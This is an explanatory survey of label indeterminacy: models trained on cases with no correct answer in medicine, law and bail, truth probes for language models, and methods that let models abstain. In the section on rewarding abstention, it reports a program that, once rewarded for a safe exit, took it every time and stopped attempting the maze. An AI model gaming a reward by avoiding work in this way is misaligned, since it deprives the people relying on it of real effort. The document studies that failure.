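Many people who survive a cardiac arrest reach intensive care in a coma. If doctors see no chance of awakening, families usually choose to withdraw life support, and the patient dies. No one can then know whether the patient would otherwise have recovered. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025) studies 2,676 patients who were comatose after cardiac arrest at one American hospital. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 1,650 of them, leaving 1,026 with a known outcome.

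They call the problem label indeterminacy: the people building a dataset have several ways to obtain a label and no principled way to choose among them. The name can mislead, because these cases are unknowable rather than indeterminate in the earlier sense. (Rating indeterminacy, a similar term, concerns human ratings and comes up in a later section.)

Unusually, the researchers also had estimates from a panel of 38 specialists, who had reviewed the records of patients who died after withdrawal and estimated each one's chance of recovery with continued treatment. Three experts assessed each of 1,428 patients. The experts chose among seven categories, from "no chance" to "more likely than not", and the researchers used the upper end of each category as a label.

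They then trained ten models that differed only in how they handled the withdrawn patients. The table gives each model's AUC on patients with known outcomes. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random patient who recovered above a random patient who did not. The table also gives the share of withdrawn patients whose predicted chance of recovery was at most 1%, a threshold that doctors often use when deciding whether to continue treatment.

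| Treatment of withdrawn patients in training | AUC, known outcomes | Withdrawn patients given at most a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 0.925 | 30.1% |
| Dropped, with known patients reweighted to resemble them | 0.925 | 31.0% |
| All labeled "no recovery" | 0.925 | 52.0% |
| Label copied from the most similar known patient | 0.924 | 23.4% |
| All three expert estimates, each with a third of the weight | 0.927 | 6.7% |
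| Average of the three estimates | 0.927 | 6.9% |
| Highest of the three estimates | 0.926 | 0.6% |
| Highest estimate, but only if all three were at most 1% or all three were above 1% | 0.926 | 10.9% |
| Highest estimate, but only if all three were at most 1% | 0.924 | 43.9% |
| Same as the previous row, with reweighting | 0.921 | 42.7% |

The models performed almost equally well on patients with known outcomes. Their AUCs differed by less than a single model's AUC typically varied from one part of the data to another. But the share of withdrawn patients with a predicted chance of at most 1% ranged from 0.6% to 52% across the models. For 323 of these patients, about one in five, at least one model predicted a chance of at most 1% and another predicted more than 10%.

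Some models made consistently more pessimistic predictions than others, but that does not explain all of the disagreement. Seventy-four patients ranked in the bottom third under one model and in the top third under another. For one patient, the model trained with the highest expert estimates predicted a chance of over 70%, while the model trained with labels copied from similar patients predicted less than 5%. For another patient, the second model predicted the higher chance.

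### Why dropping the cases is not neutral

Dropping the withdrawn patients from training amounts to assuming that they would have recovered as often as similar patients whose life support was not withdrawn. All ten models were random forests, which average many decision trees. Each tree sorts patients into small groups and predicts the average label of the group. Suppose a group contains 100 training patients with similar records, doctors withdrew life support from 95 of them, and one of the other five recovered. If training drops the 95, the predicted chance of recovery is one in five, or 20%. If it labels them "no recovery", the prediction is one in a hundred, or 1%. If it labeled them all "recovered", the prediction would be 96%.

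In general, let $w$ be the share of the group with no known outcome and $r$ the recovery rate among the rest. The three predictions are then

$$\underbrace{r}_{\text{dropped}},\qquad \underbrace{(1-w)\,r}_{\text{all labeled 0}},\qquad \underbrace{(1-w)\,r+w}_{\text{all labeled 1}}.$$

If everyone had continued treatment, the group's recovery rate would have been between the last two values, which are $w$ apart. Dropping the 95 patients picks one point in that range, because it assumes they would have recovered as often as the other five. But doctors had reasons to keep treating those five, and some of those reasons, such as what the family told them, are not in the data.

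Reweighting keeps this assumption. It gives the five known patients more influence over the forest as a whole but leaves their average at 20%. This may be why reweighting raised the share in the table only from 30.1% to 31.0%.

Comparing two of the expert treatments shows this more directly. Both include the patients whom all three experts gave at most a 1% chance, and both drop the patients on whom the experts disagreed. The only difference is whether they include the patients whom all three experts gave more than a 1% chance. The model gave at most a 1% chance to 10.9% of the withdrawn patients when training included this group, and to 43.9% when it didn't. The AUC on known outcomes was 0.926 in one case and 0.924 in the other.

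Even converting expert opinions into numbers involved a choice of this kind. Schoeffer and colleagues recorded the category "very small chance", which covers 1% to 5%, as 5%. One such estimate puts the average of three above 1%, even if the other two experts saw no chance at all. If they had recorded the lower end of each category, the models trained on averages would probably have put far more patients at or below 1%.

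A doctor would use such a model on new patients, before anyone has decided about life support. For these patients, the question still has an answer, which continued treatment could reveal. Many of them will resemble the patients who had no answer in the training data. If a pessimistic prediction leads doctors to withdraw life support, the patient's death will seem to confirm the prediction.

### Court judgments and bail decisions

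Steging and Zbiegień (2025), in *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*, applied almost the same treatments to cases from the European Court of Human Rights. A Chamber of seven judges decides most of the Court's cases. A few go on to the Grand Chamber, whose 17 judges make the final decision. The task was to predict, from the facts of a case, whether the Grand Chamber would find a violation of the right to a fair trial. The Grand Chamber had ruled on 191 of the cases in the dataset. The other 5,902 had only a Chamber judgment, and nobody knows how the Grand Chamber would have ruled on them.

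These cases have no answer only because of how the researchers posed the question. If they had asked what the Chamber decided, all 5,902 cases would have a correct label. Most earlier work on predicting judgments treats the recorded decision as the truth, implicitly assuming that the two bodies would always agree.

The nine treatments included dropping the Chamber cases, keeping the Chamber's decision as the label, copying the label of the most similar Grand Chamber case, and using the seven judges' votes in place of expert estimates. One rule recorded a violation if any judge had voted for one, and another recorded no violation if any judge had voted against. The researchers trained a long-document language model on cases from before 2015 and tested it on later ones. They scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 100 for perfect predictions and 0 for chance-level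 predictions.

The study leaves open whether the Chamber labels harmed predictions on later Grand Chamber cases. On those cases, the models trained without Chamber cases scored 18.7, or 23.1 with reweighting, while the other seven treatments scored between −5.9 and 5.5. The gap looks like heavy spillover, which would not be surprising, because each training set that included Chamber cases had 1,376 of them and only 116 from the Grand Chamber. But the test set had only 34 Grand Chamber cases, so a model that guessed at random would score between −17 and 17 about two times in three. The scores also varied a lot with the choice of training cases, with standard deviations of up to 20 points.

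Steging and Zbiegień's study gives clearer evidence about individual predictions. For one Chamber case, the average predicted probability of a violation was 0.93 when a single judge's vote was enough to label a training case "violation", and 0.02 when the training data included only unanimous Chamber decisions. They found nothing unusual about the case that would explain the difference.

Steging and Zbiegień's next study, *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026), used a much larger dataset of 90,732 Pennsylvania cases to predict whether a defendant would fail to appear in court. If a judge denies bail, the defendant stays in jail and almost always appears, so the dataset records "appeared", but nobody knows whether the defendant would have appeared if released. The researchers also treated the outcome as unknown in most other cases of pretrial detention, including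 those of defendants who had not paid their bail.

One treatment in this study keeps the label "appeared" for every detained defendant, and another changes it to "failed to appear". The table gives the MCC for three kinds of model on defendants whose behavior was known. Logistic regression is the least flexible. Boosted trees and random forests both combine many decision trees.

| Treatment of detained defendants | Logistic regression | Random forest | Boosted trees |
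|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled "appeared" | 10.8 | 11.4 | 10.6 |
| Labeled "failed to appear" | 10.4 | 9.8 | 10.6 |
| Dropped | 10.9 | 11.1 | 11.4 |
| Dropped, with the rest reweighted | 10.9 | 11.1 | 11.5 |
| Label based on similar released defendants | 10.7 | 10.5 | 11.0 |

Reversing every arbitrary label lowered the random forest's score by 1.6 points and changed the other scores by less than half a point. The random forest's drop is small but probably real, since its scores varied by only about 0.3 points between training sets. However, all the models barely beat chance and had little accuracy to lose, so these results are weak evidence that arbitrary labels wouldn't harm a model that had learned a good rule.

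The predictions changed much more. Changing the treatment generally shifted the distribution of predicted risks more than changing the kind of model did. The exception was reweighting, which again made almost no difference compared with dropping the cases. The treatments also changed which features the boosted trees relied on most. The offense and the type of attorney were always among the top three, but only nine features were in the top 15 under all five treatments.

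Steging and Zbiegień argue that each way of handling these cases also implies a view of the law. Labeling detained defendants "appeared" treats enforced appearance as if it were voluntary. Labeling them "failed to appear" treats the judge's fear as proof, and a model that learns from such labels may lead to more detentions, which supply more labels of the same kind. Dropping the cases leaves the judges' past choices unexamined, because those choices determined which defendants remain in the data. They add that a defendant can hardly contest an invented label, since nobody can show what would have happened on release.

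### Statements that are neither true nor false

A linear probe is a simple classifier whose inputs are a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a text. Like Baum and Lang's digit reader, it compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold. A truth probe is a linear probe trained to separate true statements from false ones. This training changes only the probe's weights, not the language model's.

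Most truth probes are trained only on true and false statements, which leaves out statements that are neither. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested how such probes handle these statements. They put made-up names into ordinary sentences, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". The dataset labels this sentence "neither", in line with Strawson's view, though Russell would have called it false. Other statements were about medicines and the meanings of words.

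The researchers added a calibration step to three true/false probes, so that they answered "neither" unless exactly one of the two labels was plausible. The probes still often confidently classified the invented statements as true or false. Probes with "neither" as a third class did much better across 16 language models. The three-class probes had an advantage, because only they were trained on such statements, but the comparison does show that leaving a kind of statement out of the training data isn't enough to make a probe neutral about it.

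Leaving out no-answer statements did less harm in another test. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad shifted a model's activations along the direction that each probe had learned for truth, and measured how much more this changed the probability of a sentence's correct ending than the probability of a random ending. On their scale, the effect was 0.44 for their best three-class probe and 0.16 for the simplest true/false probe, but another true/false probe reached 0.41. A probe can apparently find a direction that affects the model's output without being trained on no-answer statements.

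They also conclude that language models encode a third signal, distinct from both true and false. This signal could mark unfamiliar names rather than questions without answers, because they define a statement as "neither" for a model if what the model has learned supports neither the statement nor its negation. That definition would include a true statement about a real town that was missing from the model's training data.

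### Relabeling invented statements as true

In *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) added statements from well-known fiction, such as one that places Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean, so that the unfamiliar, invented statements could be compared with familiar ones. Language models give place names in invented statements an average probability of about 2%, compared with 15% to 20% for fictional statements and 14% to 28% for true ones.

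The researchers first trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else, using the margin-based method of Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad. They then relabeled one group of no-answer statements as "true", retrained the probe, and counted how many genuinely true statements it no longer classified as true. The activations stayed the same, so any change came from the labels. As a control, they relabeled random vectors that had the same general statistics as the activations but no meaning.

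In the current version of the study, which covers 21 language models, the median losses were small, below 2% for statements about cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for words. When the results of all the models were pooled, the probes lost between 5% and 6% of the true statements about words after invented statements were relabeled, and 4.8% after the random vectors were relabeled. Most of this loss may therefore have nothing to do with the content of the invented statements. An earlier version, with 16 models, reported that the same kind of probe had lost about a third of the true statements about words, so the result is evidently sensitive to details of the setup.

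The count of losses also omits the gains, which were larger. After one group of invented statements was relabeled "true", the probe correctly classified 88% of the true statements about words, up from 82%. About 4% of the true statements were no longer classified as true, but 11% were classified as true for the first time. The new labels had made the probe more likely to classify a statement as true. It may well have classified more false statements as true too, but the test scored only true statements, so even a probe that classified everything as true would have shown no losses.

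A simpler probe was much less stable. Its direction is the difference between the average activation of the true statements and the average of the rest. Relabeling one group of invented statements made it stop classifying 13% of the true statements about words as true, and relabeling the random vectors raised that to 79%. Dies and colleagues regard this as an artifact of the probe that reveals nothing about the language models. That is reasonable for their purpose, but the result is also a clear case of spillover. Both probes are linear and had the same data, so they could have learned the same rules. But every relabeled example shifts an average, however far it lies from the boundary, while a margin-based method depends mostly on examples near the boundary.

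In another experiment, the researchers listed 100 no-answer statements as true in the prompt, then asked the language model whether a further statement was true, false or neither. For cities and words, models stopped accepting a median of 17% to 67% of true statements, depending on the kind of statement listed, and the median was often near or above 50%. Listing invented statements usually had a larger effect than listing fictional ones.

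These losses are far larger than those of the retrained probe, but they occurred without any training. The list of a hundred sentences about places that do not exist may have changed how the model interpreted the question, perhaps by making "neither true nor false" a more likely answer. The experiment shows that context can easily change a model's answers, but it does not estimate the effect of training on the same statements.

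### When the known cases barely change

Severe spillover was possible in the hospital study because about 62% of its patients had no known outcome, too many for the general bound on spillover to exclude any rule. Yet the AUC on known outcomes hardly changed. One reason is that random forests are flexible enough to treat different kinds of patient differently. Another is probably that the label "no recovery" fit the data. Doctors tend to withdraw treatment from the sickest patients, so the label continues a pattern that already holds among patients with known outcomes, much as the label 1 continued the correct answers in the threshold example.

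The bail data fit this account less well. "Appeared" and "failed to appear" are opposites, so they cannot both continue the same pattern, and logistic regression should have had the most trouble fitting them. But it changed less than the random forest did. The scores were so close to chance that there may not have been enough of a pattern to disrupt.

The AUC can also stay stable while predictions for the known cases change, because it depends only on how a model ranks patients. If a model halved all its predictions, its AUC would stay the same, but every patient with a predicted chance between 1% and 2% would fall to 1% or below. In the hospital study, the ten models differed on some patients with known outcomes, though less than on the withdrawn ones. Reporting how many known patients cross the 1% threshold would reveal these changes.

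### Why test scores cannot settle the no-answer cases

A model's score on inputs with correct answers cannot show what it does on no-answer inputs, because its outputs on those inputs are not scored. Two models that agree on every input with a correct answer will get the same accuracy even if they disagree on every no-answer input. Adding more inputs with correct answers to the test set would not change this.

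If a test set includes no-answer cases with their recorded labels, the score favors models that learned the same labeling convention. In the human rights study, models trained with the Chamber's decisions as labels had an average MCC of 14.4 on later Chamber cases, while models trained without the Chamber cases scored 0.1. On Grand Chamber cases, the second group scored higher. A researcher who scored the models on all the later cases together would have preferred the first group, because the test set had 871 Chamber cases and only 34 Grand Chamber cases.

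Schoeffer and colleagues recommend splitting the test data into cases with known labels and cases without. Researchers can score a model in the usual way on the cases with known labels. On the rest, they can compare the predictions of models that handled such cases differently in training, without declaring any of them correct. A simple way to start is to train two models, one for each of two opposite fixed labels, and Steging and Zbiegień suggest using such a pair as lower and upper bounds. In the group of 100 patients, the two predictions would be 1% and 96%, and a doctor who saw them could tell that the 20% from dropping the cases is based on five people.

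When the gap between the two models is wide for some kind of case, no one can answer the question for those cases from the data, however they fill in the labels. Schoeffer and colleagues therefore propose predicting something else that is useful and has a correct answer, such as how experts judged similar patients in the past. The hospital already had the labels for that, because each of the 1,428 patients had three recorded opinions.

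## Letting a model decline to answer

The hospital, court and bail models had to make a prediction for every case. Other systems may abstain, which means choosing none of the ordinary labels. Abstaining is the natural response to a no-answer input, but researchers developed most abstention methods to avoid errors on inputs that do have answers. These methods look for inputs the model is likely to get wrong, but a model that has learned a convention is never wrong about the convention's labels.

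### Chow's rule

In 1970, C. K. Chow analyzed when a model should abstain. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a correct answer costs nothing and abstaining costs $c$. Let $p_{\max}(x)$ be the probability of the most probable label for an input $x$. A model that gives this label is wrong with probability $1-p_{\max}(x)$, which is also its expected cost. Abstaining costs $c$ for certain. The model should therefore abstain if

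$$1-p_{\max}(x)\ge c, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad p_{\max}(x)\le 1-c.$$

At equality the two choices cost the same, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) follows the usual practice of abstaining.

With $c=0.2$, the model should answer only if its best label has a probability above 0.8. At 0.9, answering has an expected loss of 0.1, which is better than the loss of 0.2 for abstaining. At 0.7, the expected loss from answering is 0.3, so the model should abstain. The exact probability doesn't matter as long as it is on the right side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that for this value of $c$, it makes no difference whether the probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96. If there are only two labels, $c$ should be below one half, because choosing the more likely label never has an expected loss above that.

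### What a convention does to the rule

A trained model estimates the probabilities of the recorded labels, because its training data contains no others. If a convention assigns the label 0 to every input that has no correct answer, the recorded label for those inputs is 0 with probability 1. For a model that fits the data well, the expected penalty for answering 0 is zero, so the model won't abstain. Lowering the penalty $c$ for abstaining doesn't help, because 1 is greater than $1-c$ for every positive $c$.

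If a fair coin decides the labels, each has probability one half and the model abstains. If annotators write 1 with probability $p$, then at $c=0.2$ the model abstains only if $p$ is between 0.2 and 0.8. If they write 0 for 85% of the no-answer inputs, $p$ is 0.15 and the model answers all of them.

The model that never abstains would score better on a test against the recorded labels. In the threshold example, where 30% of inputs have no answer, a flexible model trained on the convention has zero loss. One trained on coin flips abstains on that 30% and has an average loss of $0.3\times0.2=0.06$.

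A restricted model behaves less predictably. The table shows where two models abstain in the threshold example with $c=0.2$. One is flexible enough to learn the true probability of each recorded label. The other is logistic regression with a straight-line score.

| Labels above 0.7 | Flexible model abstains | Straight-line model abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | nowhere | from about 0.54 to 1 |
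| Always 1 | nowhere | nowhere |
| Fair coin | from 0.7 to 1 | from about 0.40 to 0.96 |

When the convention label is 0, the straight-line model abstains on every no-answer input, but only because its score can't rise at 0.5 and fall again at 0.7. It gives every input above 0.54 a compromise probability between 0.2 and 0.34, so it also abstains on about four fifths of the inputs whose correct answer is 1. With coin-flip labels, it abstains on all the inputs whose correct answer is 1, yet confidently answers 1 for inputs above 0.96, none of which has a correct answer.

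Fixed coin-flip labels lead to abstention only if the network doesn't memorize them, which drawing new labels in every epoch prevents.

### Ambiguous inputs and unfamiliar inputs

Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish two reasons to abstain, ambiguity and novelty. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) defines an input as ambiguous if it lies in a region where more than one label is plausible, and novel if it lies in a region with little or no training data.

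Vague and contested questions usually count as ambiguous, provided that the training labels reflect the disagreement. For example, annotators will disagree about whether a man of 180 cm is tall, or whether a joke about religion is offensive. A blurred digit that could be a 5 or a 7 is ambiguous if the training data contain similar blurs with guessed labels. If the data contain no blurs, the digit may be novel instead. A letter S is certainly novel to a program that has seen only digits.

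Some inputs with no correct answer are neither novel nor ambiguous to a model. "Is the King of France bald?" differs by one word from a question about the King of Spain, so it is hardly novel, and it isn't ambiguous if such questions are labeled "no" in the training data for every non-existent king. The same is true of many patients who died after doctors withdrew life support. They resemble patients with known outcomes, and if they are labeled "no recovery", a model may give similar patients a 1% chance of recovery, so it doesn't treat their cases as ambiguous.

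Many ambiguous inputs have correct answers. A patient with an even chance of recovery will either recover or not if treatment continues, but a model following Chow's rule would still abstain on that patient. A model that often abstains has therefore not necessarily learned to recognize questions without answers.

A single model's probabilities can't separate ambiguity from novelty, but an ensemble, which is a group of models trained separately on the same task, sometimes can. Suppose two networks each give a label a probability of one half. Their average is one half, and so is the average if one network gives the label a probability of 1 and the other gives it 0. The networks agree in one case and contradict each other in the other. Mutual information measures this disagreement. If $H$ is the entropy of a prediction, which is highest when all labels are equally likely, and $p_1,\dots,p_M$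 are the predictions of $M$ networks with average $\bar p$, then

$$I = H(\bar p)-\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^M H(p_j).$$

With two labels, the mutual information between the predicted label and the choice of network is 0 bits when every network gives each label a 50% probability, and 1 bit when half the networks are certain of one label and half are certain of the other. The entropy of the networks' average prediction is 1 bit in both cases, which is why *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) warns that entropy alone can't tell an ambiguous familiar input from a novel one.

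Separately trained networks often disagree about unfamiliar inputs. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) tested this with CIFAR-100 as the familiar images and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar ones. Mutual information, which measures this disagreement, was on average 3.2 times as high on the unfamiliar images for an ordinary ensemble and 3.4 times as high for the type the paper proposes. The probability of the top label worked better than mutual information for rejecting likely errors on familiar images. On ImageNet, *probly* (2026) found that ensembles and some methods that predict a set of probability distributions clearly outperformed a single model at detecting unfamiliar images.

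These tests measure whether a model detects a change of dataset, and nearly all the unfamiliar images have a correct label that the model cannot give. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) cautions that the ranking of methods may depend on which unfamiliar images the researchers choose, and it reports a criticism that many such tests address the wrong question. Mutual information doesn't help when the labels follow a convention, because networks that have all learned to write 0 agree, and both the mutual information and the entropy are zero.

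Training a model on unfamiliar inputs, with either coin-flip labels or equal probabilities as the target, makes those inputs ambiguous to the model instead of novel. In the paper on autonomous driving, outlier exposure has this effect, and entropy then becomes a more reliable signal. Chow's rule can therefore also handle novel inputs if the training data include enough inputs of the same kind.

### Trading coverage against errors

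Chow's rule needs a price for abstaining, which may be hard to set. Selective classification instead measures how often a model answers and how often it is wrong when it does. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, describe a selective classifier as a pair of functions. The classifier $f$ gives a label, and the selection function $g$ is 1 if the model answers and 0 if it abstains. Coverage is the share of inputs that the model answers, and risk is its error rate on those inputs:

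$$\Phi=\mathbb{E}[g(x)],\qquad R=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x)\ne y\}\,g(x)\big]}{\Phi}.$$

A model that answers 800 of 1,000 inputs and gets 8 of those answers wrong has a coverage of 80% and a risk of 1%. The aim is to minimize risk for a given coverage, or maximize coverage for a given risk.

El-Yaniv and Wiener focus on the case where the model must never be wrong. They assume that the target belongs to the function class and that every training label is correct. The best strategy is then to answer only when all the functions in the class that fit the training data agree. Since the target is one of these functions, a unanimous answer must be right. They prove that no other strategy that guarantees zero errors can answer more inputs.

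For thresholds on a line, this strategy abstains only between the largest training input labeled 0 and the smallest labeled 1. A new input lands there only if it would itself be the largest 0 or the smallest 1. At most two of the $m+1$ inputs, counting the new one, can have that position, so the chance of abstaining is at most $2/(m+1)$, or 2% with 99 examples. For any finite class $F$, El-Yaniv and Wiener show that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the model abstains on a share of inputs of at most the order of

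$$\frac{|F|+\ln(1/\delta)}{m}.$$

Linear classifiers in the plane have no such guarantee. If all inputs lie on a circle and have the same label, a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest, so the functions that fit the data give conflicting labels to every new input and the model always abstains. Coverage is much better if the inputs come from a mixture of Gaussian distributions. The strategy is also practical for linear classifiers. The program adds the new input to the training data with each label in turn, and abstains if a flat boundary can separate the data both times.

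The strategy may still answer every no-answer input. In the threshold example, suppose the builders drop the inputs above 0.7. All thresholds that fit the remaining data lie near 0.5, so they all predict 1 above 0.7, and the model answers 1. Now suppose the class also allows an upper cutoff, above which the prediction returns to 0. The data don't determine this cutoff, so the functions that fit the data disagree about every input above 0.7, and the model abstains. If the builders label those inputs 0 instead of dropping them, the functions agree again and the model answers 0. The strategy therefore abstains on no-answer inputs only if the training data don't determine their labels and the class includes functions that fit the data but disagree about those inputs.

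If the class contains only thresholds and the builders use the convention label 0, no function in the class fits the data. *Agnostic Selective Classification*, by Wiener and El-Yaniv, extends the theory to cases like this, where every function in the class may make errors. Their learner may abstain on some inputs, but on the rest it must perform as well as the best function in the class. Judged by the recorded labels, the best threshold function is "always 0", so the guarantee would compare the learner with the wrong rule.

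### Training a rejector alongside the classifier

Another approach is to learn two functions at once, a predictor $h$ and a rejector $r$, where the model abstains if $r(x)\le0$. Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, in *Learning with Rejection*, choose the pair with the lowest expected cost,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{h \text{ is wrong at } x\}\,\mathbf{1}\{r(x)>0\}+c\,\mathbf{1}\{r(x)\le0\}\big].$$

No training example is labeled "reject", so it is not a third class here. The rejector learns where abstaining gives a lower loss than answering. It does not have to learn where the target is undefined, a task that can take far more data.

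Learning a separate function for abstaining adds nothing to Chow's rule if the model is flexible enough, but it can help when the predictor is restricted. Suppose a coin flip decides the labels above 0.7 in the threshold example, and $c=0.2$. A predictor with its threshold at 0.5 and a rejector that abstains above 0.7 together have a loss of 0.06, and the predictor is right on every input that has a correct answer. A model with only one function has to abstain close to its own threshold. Its best option is to put the threshold at 0.75 and abstain on everything within 0.25 of it, for a loss of 0.10. It then never answers any input whose correct answer is 1. Cortes and colleagues use a similar example to argue for learning two functions.

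The rejector also helps when the label above 0.7 is always 0 by convention. The same pair still has a loss of 0.06, while answering 0 everywhere has a loss of 0.2. The learner therefore chooses the pair, which makes no errors on defined inputs, whereas the threshold alone was wrong on 29% of them. But the rejector helps only because no single threshold can match the convention. A predictor with two cutoffs can match every recorded label, so its loss is zero and abstaining cannot lower it.

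Finding the cheapest pair is computationally hard for most classes, so Cortes and colleagues minimize a convex function that is never smaller than the true cost. With labels $y=\pm1$, it is

$$\max\Big(1+\tfrac12\big(r(x)-y\,h(x)\big),\; c\Big(1-\frac{r(x)}{1-2c}\Big),\;0\Big).$$

They prove that the best pair under this loss makes the same decisions as Chow's rule if $h$ and $r$ can be any functions. Restricted functions may make different decisions, as the straight-line score did under logistic loss. In their experiments, the method improved on earlier ones that rejected inputs by confidence alone. *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) extends the approach to more than two labels and tests it on standard image datasets, including CIFAR-10.

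### Telling the rejector which inputs are ambiguous

If annotators can mark an input as ambiguous, the rejector can learn directly from those marks. *Binary classification with ambiguous training data* (Otani, Otsubo and colleagues, 2020) keeps the usual penalties for ordinary examples and adds a penalty $d$ for answering an example marked "ambiguous", with no penalty for abstaining on it.

They prove that coin flips can do the same job. Under a coin-flip label, answering costs one half on average and abstaining costs $c$. Subtracting $c$ from both changes nothing about which is better, and leaves a penalty of

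$$d=\tfrac12-c$$

for answering and 0 for abstaining. With $c=0.2$, a coin flip therefore acts like an "ambiguous" mark with a penalty of 0.3. The same subtraction shows how different a convention is. Its own label costs nothing, so after subtracting $c$ the "penalty" for giving that label is $-0.2$, and training rewards the model for answering.

Otani and colleagues tested their method on images of cell cultures. The task was to predict, from an image taken midway, whether the cells would end up healthy or damaged. Experts had marked 24 of the 124 cultures as ambiguous because they contained both healthy and damaged cells. The researchers used the rejector only in training, to see whether it improved the predictor on clear cases.

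| Treatment of ambiguous cultures in training | Accuracy on clear cases, no rejector | Accuracy on clear cases, with rejector |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 80.3% | 81.2% |
| Random labels | 80.6% | 82.0% |
| Marked "ambiguous" | not applicable | 81.8% |

The gains were small, and each test set held only about 20 clear cases. The method did no better than its rivals on several other datasets. Otani and colleagues didn't expect large gains, since a culture that experts can't classify carries little information about clear cases. The results suggest that random labels did no noticeable harm here, with or without a rejector.

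### Rewarding a language model for abstaining

Language models can learn to abstain through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a value $b$ in between for "I don't know". If a model estimates that its answer is correct with probability $s$, its expected reward for answering is $s$, so it should answer if $s>b$. This is Chow's rule with $c=1-b$.

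Training on this reward often fails. In a maze task with a safe exit, every reward of 0.3 or more for taking the exit led the program to take it every time and stop trying to solve the maze. The update to the model shrinks as one outcome becomes nearly certain, so a program that almost always abstains gets almost no signal to try again. Arora and colleagues therefore maximize

$$(1-b)\log p_{\text{correct}}+b\log(1-p_{\text{wrong}}),$$

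where $p_{\text{correct}}$ and $p_{\text{wrong}}$ are the probabilities of a correct and a wrong answer. The first term falls without limit as correct answers become rare, which keeps the model trying.

The new objective softens the rule. Suppose a model attempts a question with probability $a$ and is right with a fixed probability $s$ when it does. Setting the derivative with respect to $a$ to zero gives

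$$a=\frac{1-b}{1-s}\quad\text{if } s<b,\qquad a=1\quad\text{otherwise.}$$

With $b=0.8$ and $s=0.5$, the model should attempt the question 40% of the time, whereas under Chow's rule it would always abstain. If no sampled attempt succeeds, only the second term affects training, and it pushes the model toward abstaining.

On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, a small model trained this way gave wrong answers 8.9% of the time with $b=0.8$ and 79.1% of the time with $b=0$. Its rate of correct answers was only 3.1 points lower with $b=0.8$. All of these problems have answers, so the result shows that the model learned to avoid problems it couldn't solve.

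Arora and colleagues also tested the model on *AbstentionBench* (2025), a collection of datasets that includes questions with false premises, unknown answers and missing details. They scored abstentions by F1, which combines the share of abstentions that were appropriate with the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. The score rose from 0.472 at $b=0.2$ to 0.677 at $b=0.8$, compared with 0.590 for a standard version of the model without this training. A model that always abstained would score about 0.62 on the pooled questions, because 44.7% of them were unanswerable. The improvement over constant abstention seems modest, though the comparison is rough because the reported scores are averages over 20 datasets. F1 also penalizes abstaining on hard but answerable questions, even though the training rewards it.

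A threshold on a language model's existing confidence would tend to make the model answer ambiguous questions and decline some that it could answer well. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that several uncertainty scores were lower for ambiguous questions than for questions that models answered wrongly. The models had settled on one reading and answered it confidently. The scores rose when a question had several correct answers, because the models spread probability across them.

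Reinforcement learning does not prevent a model from learning arbitrary labels. If the answer key records 0 for an undefined question, the model earns a reward of 1 for writing 0 and only $b$ for abstaining.

### Teachers who say "I don't know"

The person who labels the data may also decline to answer. In *Learning From a Consistently Ignorant Teacher* (Frazier, Goldman and colleagues, 1994), the teacher declines whenever the concepts in a set classify an input differently, and the learner must decline on the same inputs.

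This makes learning harder for some classes than for others. Frazier and colleagues show that a learner can still learn $d$-dimensional boxes and monotone DNF formulas. A DNF formula joins groups of conditions with "or", as in "(fever and cough) or rash", and is monotone if it never uses "not". Combining several monotone formulas with "or" gives another monotone formula, so the same kind of formula helps describe which inputs the teacher can't label.

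For conjunctions of Horn clauses, which are rules such as "if fever and cough, then flu", the gaps make learning as hard as learning DNF formulas in general. Each group of conditions in a DNF formula, such as "fever and not cough", is a conjunction of very simple Horn clauses. If the teacher's set contains one of these simple concepts for each group, the teacher answers "no" exactly where the whole formula is false. A learner that can predict where the teacher answers "no" has therefore learned the formula, which could be any DNF formula. A shared "undefined" label caused the same difficulty for partial concept classes.

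Learning is easier if the teacher leaves questions unanswered at random and the learner doesn't have to reproduce those non-answers. In *Randomly Fallible Teachers*, Angluin and Slonim consider a learner that can ask about any input, and can also propose a formula and receive a counterexample. Even if half of its questions about inputs go unanswered, it can find a monotone DNF formula with $m$ groups and $n$ variables after an expected number of questions on the order of $mn^2$. With counterexamples alone, the task takes exponential time. *Learning Monotone DNF from a Teacher That Almost Does Not Answer* shows that a learner can still be efficient even if the fraction of questions answered is as small as one over a polynomial in the problem size.

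A teacher who guesses instead of staying silent can also be harmless if real inputs never come from the region where the guesses occur. Avrim Blum and three colleagues studied this condition in 1995, using a model in which answers may be wrong or missing near the target's boundary. Suppose the target is a threshold on a line, and answers are unreliable only within a distance $\rho$ of it. A binary search ends between an input that the teacher labeled 0 and a nearby one labeled 1. The first is at most $\rho$ above the threshold and the second is at most $\rho$ below it, so the search ends within about $\rho$ of the threshold. If no real inputs lie that close, the nonsense answers cause almost no errors.

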